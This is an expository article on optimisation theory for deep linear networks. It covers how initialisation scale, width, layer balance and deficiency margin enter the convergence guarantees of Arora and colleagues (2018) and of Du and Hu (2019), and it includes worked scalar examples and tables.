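# Initialisation scale and network width in convergence guarantees for gradient descent from Gaussian weights

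## The setting: gradient descent on a product of Gaussian matrices

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly moves every weight a small distance against the gradient of a loss. The starting weights are usually random, mostly drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Practitioners choose the standard deviation of this distribution, called the initialisation scale, and the number of units in each hidden layer, called the width. Both affect whether training works. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems that give conditions under which gradient descent quickly minimises the training loss, even though the loss is a non-convex function of the weights. The conditions on scale and width differ greatly between theorems.

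Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that gradient descent converges fast from small weights that nearly match between adjacent layers. Du and Hu (2019) proved in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that it also converges fast from independent Gaussian weights when the layers are very wide. Both results concern linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers. Nonlinear networks are much harder to analyse, and a general theory of training finite ones from arbitrary starting weights remains elusive, according to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026).

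### The network, the loss and the starting weights

A linear network multiplies its input x by a chain of weight matrices, W(L)⋯W(2)W(1)x, where the depth L is the number of matrices and m is the width of the hidden layers. The product W = W(L)⋯W(1), called the end-to-end matrix, determines the function the network computes. If m is at least the smaller of the input and output dimensions, the network can represent every linear map. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than the best fit needs, since a single matrix could represent the same maps with fewer.

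The columns of a matrix X are the n training inputs, and the columns of Y are the desired outputs. The squared loss is ½‖WX − Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the target matrix Φ is the linear map that minimises it. Much of the theory assumes whitened data, which are inputs transformed beforehand so that their second-moment matrix XXᵀ/n is the identity. Arora and colleagues note that for whitened data, the loss averaged over examples equals ½‖W − Φ‖² plus a constant, with Φ = YXᵀ/n. Training then amounts to finding factors whose product is Φ.

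Gradient descent with step size η updates all layers at once, replacing each W(j) by W(j) − η ∂ℓ/∂W(j). As the step size goes to zero, the weights follow a smooth curve that solves dW(j)/dt = −∂ℓ/∂W(j). Many proofs start with this limit, called gradient flow, because the algebra is simpler. The goal is to prove a linear rate, meaning that the loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so that reaching error ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). At depth one, the loss on whitened data is smooth and strongly convex, and a linear rate is a textbook result.

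Each entry of each weight matrix is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the initialisation scale. Du and Hu instead use standard deviation 1 and multiply the product of the matrices by 1/√(m^(L−1)·d), where d is the output dimension, so that the expected squared length of the output equals that of the input. Spreading this factor evenly over the L layers gives an ordinary network with s = (m^(L−1)·d)^(−1/(2L)), and gradient descent follows the same path if the step size is multiplied by s². With two layers, one output and a width of 10,000, their initialisation corresponds to s = 0.1.

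### Why the loss is non-convex

The map from x to Wx is linear and the loss is a convex function of W, but when W is a product of matrices, the loss is not convex in the factors. For example, take a network with two scalar weights u and v, and suppose the best value of uv is 1. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

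In the matrix case, replacing W(1) by MW(1) and W(2) by W(2)M⁻¹ for any invertible M leaves the product unchanged. The global minima therefore form one or more connected, unbounded sets, and none is isolated. Wendin and Altafini (2025) survey this landscape for gradient flow in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They report that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is global and every other critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a saddle.

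The absence of bad minima does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent converges. It helps a great deal with two layers, because every saddle then has a direction of negative curvature along which the loss falls. With three or more layers, a saddle may have no such direction. For example, all second derivatives of the loss (y − uvw)²/2 vanish at the origin, so the general theorems on escaping saddles do not apply. The convergence proofs instead follow the trajectory of gradient descent.

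### Two scalar weights, worked in full

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with loss ℓ = (y − uv)²/2. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

du/dt = (y − uv)v,  dv/dt = (y − uv)u.

Differentiating the loss along this path gives dℓ/dt = −(y − uv)²(u² + v²), which is −2(u² + v²)ℓ. The loss therefore falls at relative rate 2(u² + v²). Differentiating u² − v² gives 2uv(y − uv) − 2uv(y − uv) = 0, so the difference d = u² − v², the imbalance between the two layers, keeps its starting value for ever. Since (u² + v²)² = d² + 4(uv)², the relative rate is also

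2√(d² + 4(uv)²),

a formula that Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, take as the starting point for their work on matrices. It has a constant part, d, and a part that changes as the product uv approaches y.

The table shows three starting points with y = 1. The fifth column is the time gradient flow needs to bring |1 − uv| down to 0.001. The last column is 2/(u² + v²) at the minimum the flow reaches.

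| Start (u, v) | Imbalance d | Relative rate at the start | Relative rate at the minimum | Time to error 0.001 | Step-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.0004 | 4 | 8.1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| (10, 0.1) | 99.99 | loss already 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.02 |

With small starting weights of (0.01, 0.01), the loss at first falls by only 0.04 per cent per unit of time, but the weights grow roughly exponentially and their product reaches one half after about 4.6 units. A proof that uses only the starting rate does not account for this growth, so it would allow about 34,500 units for a millionfold reduction in loss that takes 8.1.

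The start (1, 0) has the same loss, to three decimal places, and no slow phase. Its imbalance is 1, so its relative rate is always at least 2|d| = 2, whatever the product is. Min and colleagues call this sufficient imbalance. Their other condition, sufficient margin, holds when |y| exceeds the starting error |y − uv|. The loss never rises, so the product then stays away from zero, and the relative rate is at least 4(|y| − |y − uv|), with uv taken at the start. Either condition is enough, but if neither holds, the flow can fail. From (0.01, −0.01), the imbalance is zero and the product has the wrong sign, so both weights shrink towards the saddle at the origin and the loss settles at ½. Whether a small, exactly balanced start succeeds depends on the signs of its weights, and two independent Gaussian weights have opposite signs half the time.

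The point (10, 0.1) is already a minimum, and it illustrates only the limit on the step size. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, study gradient descent with finite steps on this loss. At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is u² + v², so steps much above 2/(u² + v²) overshoot. If v moves from 0.1 to 0.11, the product is off by 0.1. A step of size 0.01 then removes nearly all of the error, whereas a step of size 0.03 changes it to −0.2, and a second step of that size changes it to 0.4.

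Gradient descent with finite steps also shrinks the imbalance d, which gradient flow conserves exactly. Beneventano and Woodworth show that each step multiplies d by 1 − η²(y − uv)². Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step reduces d by one per cent, and the whole run reduces it by between four and five per cent. The conservation law is therefore a good approximation for small steps, but a proof about gradient descent has to account for the change in d.

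The same law holds for matrices. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient flow leaves W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1) − W(j)W(j)ᵀ unchanged for every pair of adjacent linear layers. This matrix is the imbalance of the pair, and the weights are balanced when it is zero. The paper also describes the matrix version of the problem at (10, 0.1). If one factor has size δ and the other 1/δ, a small change in the small factor greatly changes its gradient, even near a global minimum.

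As a result, the usual tools of optimisation do not apply directly. A standard way to prove a linear rate is to use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the excess loss for some constant μ > 0. In the scalar example the squared gradient norm is exactly 2(u² + v²)ℓ, so u² + v² takes the place of μ, but it is zero at the origin and has no upper limit. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-layer linear networks in general have no positive PL constant, and no finite smoothness constant, valid for all weights. Any such constant must therefore be derived for the region that training visits.

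### The preconditioner

In the scalar example the product p = uv obeys dp/dt = −(u² + v²)(p − y). The term p − y is the gradient of the plain one-weight model with loss (p − y)²/2. Splitting the weight in two has multiplied that gradient by u² + v² and done nothing else. The general case works the same way. Write A(j) for the product of the layers above layer j and B(j) for the product of the layers below it, with an identity matrix where there are none. On whitened data gradient flow moves the end-to-end matrix by

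dW/dt = −Σⱼ A(j)A(j)ᵀ (W − Φ) B(j)ᵀB(j),

where the sum runs over the L layers. If one lists the entries of W − Φ as a long vector r, the right-hand side is −Pr for a positive semidefinite matrix P that depends on the current weights. This P is the preconditioner; some authors call it the Gram matrix.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, introduced this view of depth and computed P for balanced weights. Its eigenvalues then depend only on the singular values of the end-to-end matrix. Each pair of singular values σ and τ gives one eigenvalue, the sum over j from 1 to L of σ^(2(L−j)/L)·τ^(2(j−1)/L), which is σ + τ for two layers. For two layers without balance, the smallest eigenvalue of P is the smallest eigenvalue of W(2)W(2)ᵀ plus the smallest eigenvalue of W(1)ᵀW(1), so the sum can be positive even when one term is zero. Zhang and Peyré (October 2026),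 in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, base their theorem on lower bounds for these two terms that hold throughout training.

The proofs share a template with three parts, all of them statements about P.

A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of P gives the convergence rate. Under gradient flow, the loss ½‖r‖² changes at rate −rᵀPr. If every eigenvalue of P is at least a throughout training, this rate is at most −2a times the loss, so the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2at). In the scalar example, a is the smallest value of u² + v² along the path.

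An upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of P determines the step size. One step of gradient descent turns r into (I − ηP)r plus terms of order η² and higher. If the eigenvalues of P lie between a and b and η is at most 1/b, multiplying r by I − ηP reduces its norm to at most 1 − ηa times its previous value. With η = 1/b this factor is 1 − a/b, so the number of steps grows like (b/a)·log(1/ε). The proof must also show that the higher-order terms are too small to cancel this decrease.

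The two computations above need both bounds at every step, but the random draw gives information only about the first. Du and Hu prove three statements together by induction on the step: the loss has fallen at the claimed rate so far, no layer has moved farther than a fixed radius from its start, and the singular values of the partial products are still close to their starting values. Because the loss falls geometrically, the gradients add up to a finite total, which limits how far the weights can move. This keeps the singular values close to their starting values, which guarantees the rate for one more step. The argument works because their wide layers put training in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move relative to their starting size. Arora and colleagues don't require the weights to stay near their start. They instead assume a deficiency margin, which means that the starting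 end-to-end matrix is closer to Φ than any rank-deficient matrix can be. The margin is preserved as long as the loss never rises, and near-balance converts it into a bound on P.

### Two condition numbers

The ratio b/a bounds a condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a positive semidefinite matrix. Gradient descent needs roughly a hundred times as many steps with a condition number of 100 as with a condition number of 1. Two condition numbers matter here.

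The data condition number κ is the condition number of XᵀX. A large κ slows training even for the plain linear model, because directions in which the inputs vary little have small gradients. Whitening sets κ to 1. Du and Hu do not whiten the data but include X in the definition of their preconditioner, so that both difficulties appear in one matrix. They show that its largest eigenvalue is at most 3L/d times that of XᵀX, and its smallest is at least 0.3L/d times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX. The ratio is therefore at most 10κ, and the number of steps is of order κ·log(1/ε), as for plain regression. In their argument, the required width also depends on κ, because the weights have more time to move when training is slower.

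The condition number of the preconditioner P depends on the weights, so it can be large even when the data are whitened. If a balanced two-layer network has an end-to-end matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01, the eigenvalues of P run from 0.02 to 2, a ratio of 100. With three balanced layers and the same end-to-end matrix, the ratio is about 460.

### Which scales and widths

If the hidden layer in the scalar example has m units, the weights are two vectors with m entries each, the network computes their inner product, and the preconditioner is the sum of their squared norms. For Gaussian entries of scale s, this sum has mean 2ms² and a standard deviation of about 2s²√m, while the output of the untrained network is typically of size s²√m. Widening the layer therefore increases the preconditioner faster than the output and reduces the preconditioner's spread relative to its mean.

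With m = 10,000 and a target of 1, the preconditioner at s = 0.1 starts near 200, give or take 2, and hardly changes during training. At s = 0.01 it starts near 2 and grows to about 2.8. At s = 0.001 it starts near 0.02 and ends near 2, so its starting value hardly predicts how fast most of the training goes. A convergence proof at s = 0.1 can rely on the random draw alone, but at the smaller scales it has to follow the preconditioner as it changes. The question is then which pairs of s and m make the bounds on the preconditioner hold throughout training, and what else the theorems must assume about the data, the target or the balance between layers when s or m is small.

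"Du and colleagues (2019)" can refer to three different papers. The paper by Du and Hu treats deep linear networks. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a 2019 conference, treats two-layer networks with the ReLU nonlinearity max(z, 0). *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is sometimes grouped with the ReLU paper, but its theorems cover deep networks with smooth nonlinearities such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), and exclude ReLU. All three proofs bound the smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix and show that the bound holds throughout training. Of the three, only the paper by Du and Hu treats the same deep linear networks and squared loss as Arora and colleagues, so the direct comparison of scale and width is between those two.

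## Arora and colleagues (2018): small weights, nearly matched between layers

In the convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues, each hidden layer needs only as many units as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, so a network with one output may have hidden layers of a single unit. But the starting weights must be nearly balanced and have a deficiency margin.

### The theorem

Write σ_min for the smallest singular value of a matrix. The rank-deficient matrix nearest to Φ lies at distance σ_min(Φ), so the end-to-end matrix W has deficiency margin c if

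‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c.

The theorem assumes whitened data and a starting margin c > 0. Every pair of adjacent layers must satisfy

‖W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1) − W(j)W(j)ᵀ‖ ≤ c² / (256 L³ ‖Φ‖^(2(L−1)/L)),

and the step size must satisfy

η ≤ c^((4L−2)/L) / (6144 L³ ‖Φ‖^((6L−4)/L)).

The loss ½‖W − Φ‖² then falls from its starting value ℓ(0) to ε or less within

T = log(ℓ(0)/ε) / (η c^(2(L−1)/L))

steps. This is a linear rate, but the constants are severe. Take three layers, a single output, a target of norm 1 and a generous margin of ½, which means that W starts within ½ of the target. The permitted imbalance is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, the largest step size is 6 × 10⁻⁷, and a millionfold reduction of the loss takes up to 58 million steps. Halving the margin multiplies that number by about 25.

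A positive margin also implies that Φ has full rank, since otherwise σ_min(Φ) would be zero. Arora and colleagues note that the analysis extends to rank-deficient targets if the starting end-to-end matrix has the same null spaces as Φ, which a random start would not have.

### The proof for gradient flow

The idea is clearest for gradient flow from exactly balanced weights, which stay balanced. Consider the product of the top two layers, multiplied by its own transpose:

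W(L)W(L−1)W(L−1)ᵀW(L)ᵀ.

Balance means that W(L−1)W(L−1)ᵀ in the middle equals W(L)ᵀW(L), so the whole expression is (W(L)W(L)ᵀ)². Repeating the substitution down to the first layer gives WWᵀ = (W(L)W(L)ᵀ)^L. The partial product A(j) of the L − j layers above layer j therefore satisfies A(j)A(j)ᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((L−j)/L), and likewise B(j)ᵀB(j) = (WᵀW)^((j−1)/L) for the layers below. The preconditioner P then depends only on the end-to-end matrix. As Arora and colleagues point out in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, the hidden widths no longer appear in the equation, which is why the convergence theorem only requires the hidden layers to be wide enough for W to have full rank.

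Each eigenvalue of P is a sum of L products of powers of two singular values of W, and the exponents in each product add up to 2(L−1)/L. If W is square, both singular values are at least σ_min(W), so every eigenvalue is at least L·σ_min(W)^(2(L−1)/L). If W is rectangular, one of the two may be zero, and then a single term of the sum survives. In either case

every eigenvalue of P ≥ σ_min(W)^(2(L−1)/L).

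The loss therefore falls at relative rate at least 2σ_min(W)^(2(L−1)/L), as long as σ_min(W) stays away from zero. The margin guarantees this. Changing a matrix by an amount of norm x moves each of its singular values by at most x, so

σ_min(W) ≥ σ_min(Φ) − ‖W − Φ‖.

Initially, the right-hand side is at least c. Under gradient flow the loss never increases, so neither does ‖W − Φ‖, and σ_min(W) stays at least c. The loss therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2c^(2(L−1)/L)·t). For two scalar weights, the square-matrix version of the bound gives a relative rate of 4c, the same as under the sufficient margin of Min and colleagues.

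### Finite steps and approximate balance

Because finite steps change the imbalance, the full proof must show that the weights remain nearly balanced throughout training. It does this by induction on three statements: the imbalance of every pair of adjacent layers is at most twice the permitted starting value, the loss falls at each step by at least half of what gradient flow would predict, and no layer has a singular value above (4‖Φ‖)^(1/L).

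Each step can add to the imbalance an amount proportional to η²‖W − Φ‖², and the decrease of the loss limits the sum of these additions. Every step lowers the loss by at least ½ηc^(2(L−1)/L)‖W − Φ‖², and the total decrease cannot exceed the starting loss, which is at most ½‖Φ‖². Hence the sum of η‖W − Φ‖² over all steps is at most ‖Φ‖²/c^(2(L−1)/L), and the total added imbalance is at most

16 η ‖Φ‖^((4L−2)/L) / c^(2(L−1)/L).

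For this to stay below the imbalance allowed at initialisation, η must satisfy the theorem's condition with 4096 in place of 6144. So the step size is tiny mainly to preserve balance.

The factor c² in the permitted imbalance arises in a similar way. When the layers are unbalanced, σ_min(W) no longer determines the smallest eigenvalue of P exactly. The error is proportional to the imbalance, and for the proof to work, the error must be smaller than a fraction of c².

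### Failures without margin or without balance

Arora and colleagues call both assumptions necessary, in the sense that gradient descent can fail if either is missing. For balance, their example multiplies half of the layers by a large number A and divides the other half by A, which leaves the end-to-end matrix and its margin unchanged. For instance, if two scalar weights are u = 18 and v = 0.045 and the target is 1, the product and the margin are both 0.81. With a step size of 0.1, the next three products are about 7, −184 and −55,000. In general, for any step size, however small, there is an unbalanced start with a good margin from which the loss never falls below a positive constant.

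The start in this result depends on the step size, and gradient descent does converge from (18, 0.045) if the step size is below about 0.006. The example shows that no single step size works for all starts with a given margin, but it leaves open whether gradient descent converges from a particular unbalanced start if the step size is small enough.

The counterexample for the margin holds at every step size. Let the depth be even, start every layer at the identity matrix, and let the target Φ be symmetric with an eigenvalue −λ < 0. The layers are then exactly balanced. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long had shown that here all layers remain equal to one another and diagonal in the eigenbasis of Φ. The end-to-end matrix is therefore an even power of a symmetric matrix, so it has no negative eigenvalue, and the loss never falls below ½λ². With Φ = diag(1, −1), for example, the identity is at distance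 2 from the target, while the nearest rank-deficient matrix is at distance 1.

Despite these two examples, an individual run can converge without meeting either condition. With target 1, gradient flow converges from the scalar start (1, 0), which meets neither condition.

### How the scale affects each condition

Suppose now that all weights are independent Gaussians of scale s. Arora and colleagues treat the two conditions separately. For balance, they show that the imbalance of every pair is at most δ with probability at least

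1 − 10 L s⁴ D³ / δ²,

where D is the largest of the layer dimensions, including input and output. For fixed δ, this approaches 1 as s shrinks.

For the margin, they consider a single output and at least 20 inputs. If s is small enough relative to the target, the end-to-end matrix has some positive margin with probability close to one half. The reason is that with one output, W and Φ are vectors and the nearest rank-deficient matrix to Φ is zero. A short vector W is closer to Φ than zero is if it points to Φ's side of the origin, which a random direction does half the time. But the margin is never larger than ‖W‖, which is tiny if s is. To have margin c with probability at least 0.49, their result needs

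s ≥ C L (c‖Φ‖ / m^(L−1))^(1/(2L)),

where C is an absolute constant.

Small weights are therefore likely to be balanced and to have a margin, but the margin is small and the guaranteed rate slow. Large weights put both conditions at risk. Arora and colleagues compare this trade-off with the vanishing and exploding gradients that practitioners see when the scale is badly chosen. They don't determine how likely independent Gaussian weights are to meet both conditions at once. Cohen, a co-author, writes in the blog post *optimization beyond landscape* (2018) that small random weights are approximately balanced and have a margin with positive probability. Both statements are true, but they don't imply that the theorem applies, because the imbalance it permits depends on the margin.

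### Independent Gaussian layers miss the balance condition

The margin c can exceed neither ‖W‖ nor ‖Φ‖. Therefore c²/‖Φ‖^(2(L−1)/L) is at most c^(2/L), and the permitted imbalance is at most

‖W‖^(2/L) / (256 L³).

In a network with m inputs, hidden layers of width m and one output, the mean of ‖W‖² is m^L·s^(2L), so ‖W‖^(2/L) is about s²m and the limit is about s²m/(256L³). The imbalance of two adjacent m × m Gaussian layers is a matrix with m² entries, nearly all with variance 2ms⁴, so its norm is about √2·s²m^1.5. This exceeds the limit by a factor of about 362·L³·√m, which does not depend on s. Making the weights smaller reduces the limit at least as fast as it reduces the imbalance.

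For two layers, an exact identity confirms the estimate. Let A = W(1)W(1)ᵀ and B = W(2)ᵀW(2). Then

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖W(2)W(1)‖².

For m = 32, the three terms on the right have means of 66,560, 1,088 and 2,048 in units of s⁴. Subtracting the third from the sum of the first two leaves 65,600, so the imbalance is about 256s². The theorem permits at most ‖W(2)W(1)‖/2048, or about 0.016s². The imbalance could be that small only if the third term nearly cancelled the first two, but their sum is about 33 times the third.

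| Network (one output) | Typical imbalance | Most the theorem can permit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2, 32 inputs, m = 32 | 256 s² | 0.016 s² | 16,000 |
| L = 3, 32 inputs, m = 32 | 260 s² | 0.0046 s² | 56,000 |
| L = 3, 128 inputs, m = 32 | 681 s² | 0.0074 s² | 93,000 |
| L = 8, 128 inputs, m = 32 | 681 s² | 0.00029 s² | 2,300,000 |

The gap arises because Gaussian matrices are rarely close to rank one. With one output, W(L)ᵀW(L) has rank one, so exact balance forces every layer to have rank one. A wide Gaussian matrix has many singular values of similar size, which keeps it far from rank one at any scale. Only very narrow networks have a chance of being balanced enough, and even with two scalar weights, u² and v² are close enough in only about one draw in 6,400, and half of those draws have the wrong sign.

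The last column also assumes the most favourable case, a target no larger than the starting end-to-end matrix. For a target of norm 1, small weights exceed the permitted imbalance by far more. With three layers, m = 32 and s = 10⁻⁴, the end-to-end matrix has norm around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The margin is at most that norm, so the permitted imbalance is at most 5 × 10⁻²⁴, while the actual imbalance is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

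Other work describes random weights as balanced in a weaker sense. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) proves that many common random initialisations are λ-balanced in expectation, and in probability as the network grows. Weights are λ-balanced when the imbalance matrix is λ times the identity, so λ = 0 is ordinary balance. This is compatible with the calculation above. If s² = 1/m, each off-diagonal entry of the imbalance has variance 2/m and vanishes as m grows. But the proof uses the norm of the whole matrix, which has about m² such entries, so the norm grows like √(2m) while the theorem's limit stays near 1/(256L³).

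One part of the argument also holds when λ is nonzero. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that, for deep linear networks with square layers under a relaxed balance condition with parameter λ, the end-to-end matrix still follows an equation determined by W and the initialisation. The equation of Arora and colleagues is the case λ = 0.

The theorem can still apply later in training. Under gradient flow the imbalance stays constant while W grows, so it becomes small relative to the weights. With three layers, m = 32 and a target of norm 1, a run that has come within ½ of the target satisfies the balance condition if s was below about 0.0004. This argument lacks a proof that training from independent Gaussian weights gets that far instead of approaching the saddle at the origin. Later theorems use other arguments to prove convergence without balance.

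### Balanced initialisation

Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the layers jointly. They draw the end-to-end matrix W at random and compute its singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. They then set the last layer to UΣ^(1/L), the first to Σ^(1/L)Vᵀ and all others to Σ^(1/L), padding with zeros where a layer is wider than Σ. The layers are then exactly balanced and their product is W, so only the margin depends on the random draw.

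With one output, this leads to a guarantee with constant probability. Let the entries of W be independent Gaussians with standard deviation q, which differs from the scale s of the individual weights, and let d₀ be the number of inputs. For any probability p below one half there are constants such that, if d₀ is large enough and q is at most a constant times ‖Φ‖/d₀, gradient descent converges with probability at least p for step sizes up to

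η = (q²d₀)^(4−2/L) / (10⁵ L³ ‖Φ‖^(10−6/L)),

within

(4/η)·[ln 4·(‖Φ‖/(q²d₀))^(2−2/L) + ‖Φ‖^(2/L−2)·ln(‖Φ‖²/(8ε))]

steps. The sum in brackets reflects a proof in two stages. At first the margin is only about q²d₀/(2‖Φ‖), since a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to Φ. Once the loss has fallen by a factor of four or so, the margin is ‖Φ‖/2, and a second application of the main theorem gives a much faster rate.

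For p = ¼, an input dimension of 100 is enough, provided q is at most ‖Φ‖/(10d₀). If d₀ = 100, ‖Φ‖ = 1, L = 3 and q = 0.001, the largest value permitted, then q²d₀ = 10⁻⁴ and the step size is at most 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰. Reaching ε = 10⁻⁵ takes up to 7 × 10²⁵ steps, nearly all of them in the first stage. Multiplying the number of steps by the step size gives an equivalent gradient-flow time of about 1.2 million units.

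The flow is really much faster. For one output and ‖Φ‖ = 1, the end-to-end equation reduces to two numbers, the length ρ of W and the cosine ν of its angle with Φ:

dρ/dt = L ρ^(2−2/L) (ν − ρ),  dν/dt = ρ^(1−2/L) (1 − ν²).

When training starts from ρ = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, typical values for this example, the loss reaches 10⁻⁵ after about 10 units of time. The theorem's bound is loose because it uses the starting margin throughout the first stage, even though W grows a hundredfold during that stage.

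The second equation also shows that no margin is needed here, because the cosine increases whenever it is above −1, so W turns towards the target even from the wrong side. Only an exactly opposite start fails, and a random draw produces one with probability zero. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to a theorem about gradient descent. They bound the distance between the discrete and continuous paths in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian near the continuous one, and show that small balanced starts keep this eigenvalue from becoming very negative. Gradient descent with a small enough step therefore stays close to the flow's path, and for one output and whitened data it converges almost surely from random balanced weights near zero. In the example above, their bound on the time for gradient flow is about 21,000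 units, still far above 10 but well below 1.2 million.

Bottlenecks complicate convergence when there are several outputs. *On Non-local Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks* analyses gradient flow from arbitrary balanced starts in networks where at least one layer has a single neuron. Some paths end at saddle points, and those that reach a global minimum do so in stages, at rates ranging from polynomial to linear.

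### The experiments

Arora and colleagues tested both kinds of initialisation on a regression task from a public data repository. The task is to predict a single ethanol value from gas-sensor readings, using 2,565 examples with 128 features each. They whitened the inputs, scaled the target to norm 1, and used hidden layers of width 32. For each initialisation scale, they tried step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 1 and recorded the fewest steps needed to bring the loss within 10⁻⁵ of its minimum.

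With independent Gaussian layers, networks of depth three trained in a few hundred steps or fewer over a range of initialisation scales, and took orders of magnitude longer above or below it. At depth eight this range was narrow, and many runs outside it had not converged after a million steps. Balanced initialisation converged quickly at both depths for almost every standard deviation Arora and colleagues tried.

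The smallest step size searched in these runs was about 10¹⁶ times the one that the guarantee for balanced initialisation allows in the similar example above. The depth-three network with independent layers (third row of the table) has an imbalance about 93,000 times too large for the main theorem, yet gradient descent converged within a few hundred steps. Near-balance at the start, in the theorem's sense, therefore does not explain why these runs succeeded.

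The band narrows with depth because the norm of the end-to-end matrix, which is about s^L·m^((L−1)/2)·√d₀ for independent layers, changes faster with s in deeper networks. In this network, the norm falls from 1 to 0.01 as s falls from 0.14 to 0.03 with three layers, but from 0.16 to only 0.09 with eight. For hidden layers of width one, this difficulty can make the number of steps grow exponentially with depth.

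Balanced initialisation removes this dependence because it sets the size of W directly. The two methods therefore differ both in balance and in what the scale on the horizontal axis means. At depth eight, a hundredfold range of q corresponds to less than a twofold range in the size of the individual layers. Some of the apparent robustness of balanced initialisation comes from this rescaling, but the experiment does not show how much.

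In one of the three-layer runs, with independent layers at s = 0.001, Arora and colleagues also tracked the imbalance during training. It stayed small compared with the weights, as the analysis of finite steps predicts.

Their last experiment was outside the theorem's setting. They trained a tutorial network on MNIST handwritten digits, with ReLU layers of width 128 and 32, a classification loss and stochastic gradient descent on batches of 100 examples. They kept the default step size of 0.01 and compared the training loss after ten passes through the data. Balanced initialisation, computed as if the network were linear, gave faster and more stable training across scales. This is weak evidence about nonlinear training in general because they tested only one small network with one step size.

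### More than one output

Du and Hu criticise the 2018 result because its balanced initialisation needs a singular value decomposition that nobody uses in practice, and because its condition on the initial loss holds with exponentially small probability when the input and output dimensions are large.

Starting every layer at the identity gives exact balance without the decomposition, and it has a margin if the target lies within distance 0.5 of the identity. Arora and colleagues thereby improve on the radius of 1/(10e), or about 0.037, that follows from the work of Bartlett, Helmbold and Long. Training can also be modified to favour balance by penalising large weights, because among all pairs of scalars with a given product, the balanced pair has the smallest sum of squares. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) establishes a minimum principle of this kind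 for deep linear networks and proposes regularising gradient flows with convergence guarantees. These guarantees do not cover plain gradient descent from independent Gaussian weights, because the flows change the algorithm.

The objection to the margin is harder to escape. With a single output, zero is the rank-deficient matrix nearest to Φ, so a small step in the right direction is enough. With two or more inputs and outputs, a full-rank target satisfies ‖Φ‖ > σ_min(Φ), and zero is farther from Φ than the nearest rank-deficient matrix. Since ‖W − Φ‖ ≥ ‖Φ‖ − ‖W‖, a margin then requires

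‖W‖ > ‖Φ‖ − σ_min(Φ).

Small weights cannot satisfy this condition, however well balanced they are. With ten inputs, ten outputs and an orthogonal target, which is the best-conditioned case, σ_min(Φ) = 1 and ‖Φ‖ = √10. W must then lie within distance 1 of the target in a space of 100 dimensions, which requires a norm of more than 2.16. If the entries of W are independent Gaussians, the probability that W lies this close is below 10⁻³⁴, whatever their standard deviation.

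## Du and Hu (2019): wide layers with independent Gaussian weights

With ten inputs and ten outputs, independent Gaussian weights almost never produce a deficiency margin. Du and Hu's guarantee requires neither a deficiency margin nor balanced weights, but the required width grows with the cube of the data condition number κ.

### The theorem

The theorem uses Du and Hu's own scaling, with weights of standard deviation 1 and the factor 1/√(m^(L−1)·d) in front of the network, where d is the number of outputs. Let r be the rank of the input matrix X. In this section, σ_max and σ_min are the largest and the smallest nonzero singular values of a matrix, so κ = σ_max(X)²/σ_min(X)². For a failure probability δ, the theorem requires a width of

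m ≥ C·L·max{ r κ³ d (1 + σ_max(Φ)²), r κ³ log(r/δ), log L },

where C is a universal constant of unspecified value, and a step size of

η ≤ d / (3L σ_max(X)²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after t steps then satisfies

ℓ(t) − ℓ* ≤ (1 − ηL σ_min(X)²/(4d))^t · (ℓ(0) − ℓ*),

where ℓ* is the smallest loss that any linear map achieves. If several maps achieve it, Φ is one with the smallest σ_max.

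For a target of bounded size, the required width is of order L·r·κ³·d, up to logarithmic factors. At the largest permitted step size, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/(12κ), so reaching error ε takes O(κ log(1/ε)) steps, the same order as for plain regression. This count does not depend on depth, because a deeper network needs a smaller step size but has a proportionally larger preconditioner. If κ = 1, reducing the excess loss by a factor of a million takes at most about 160 steps.

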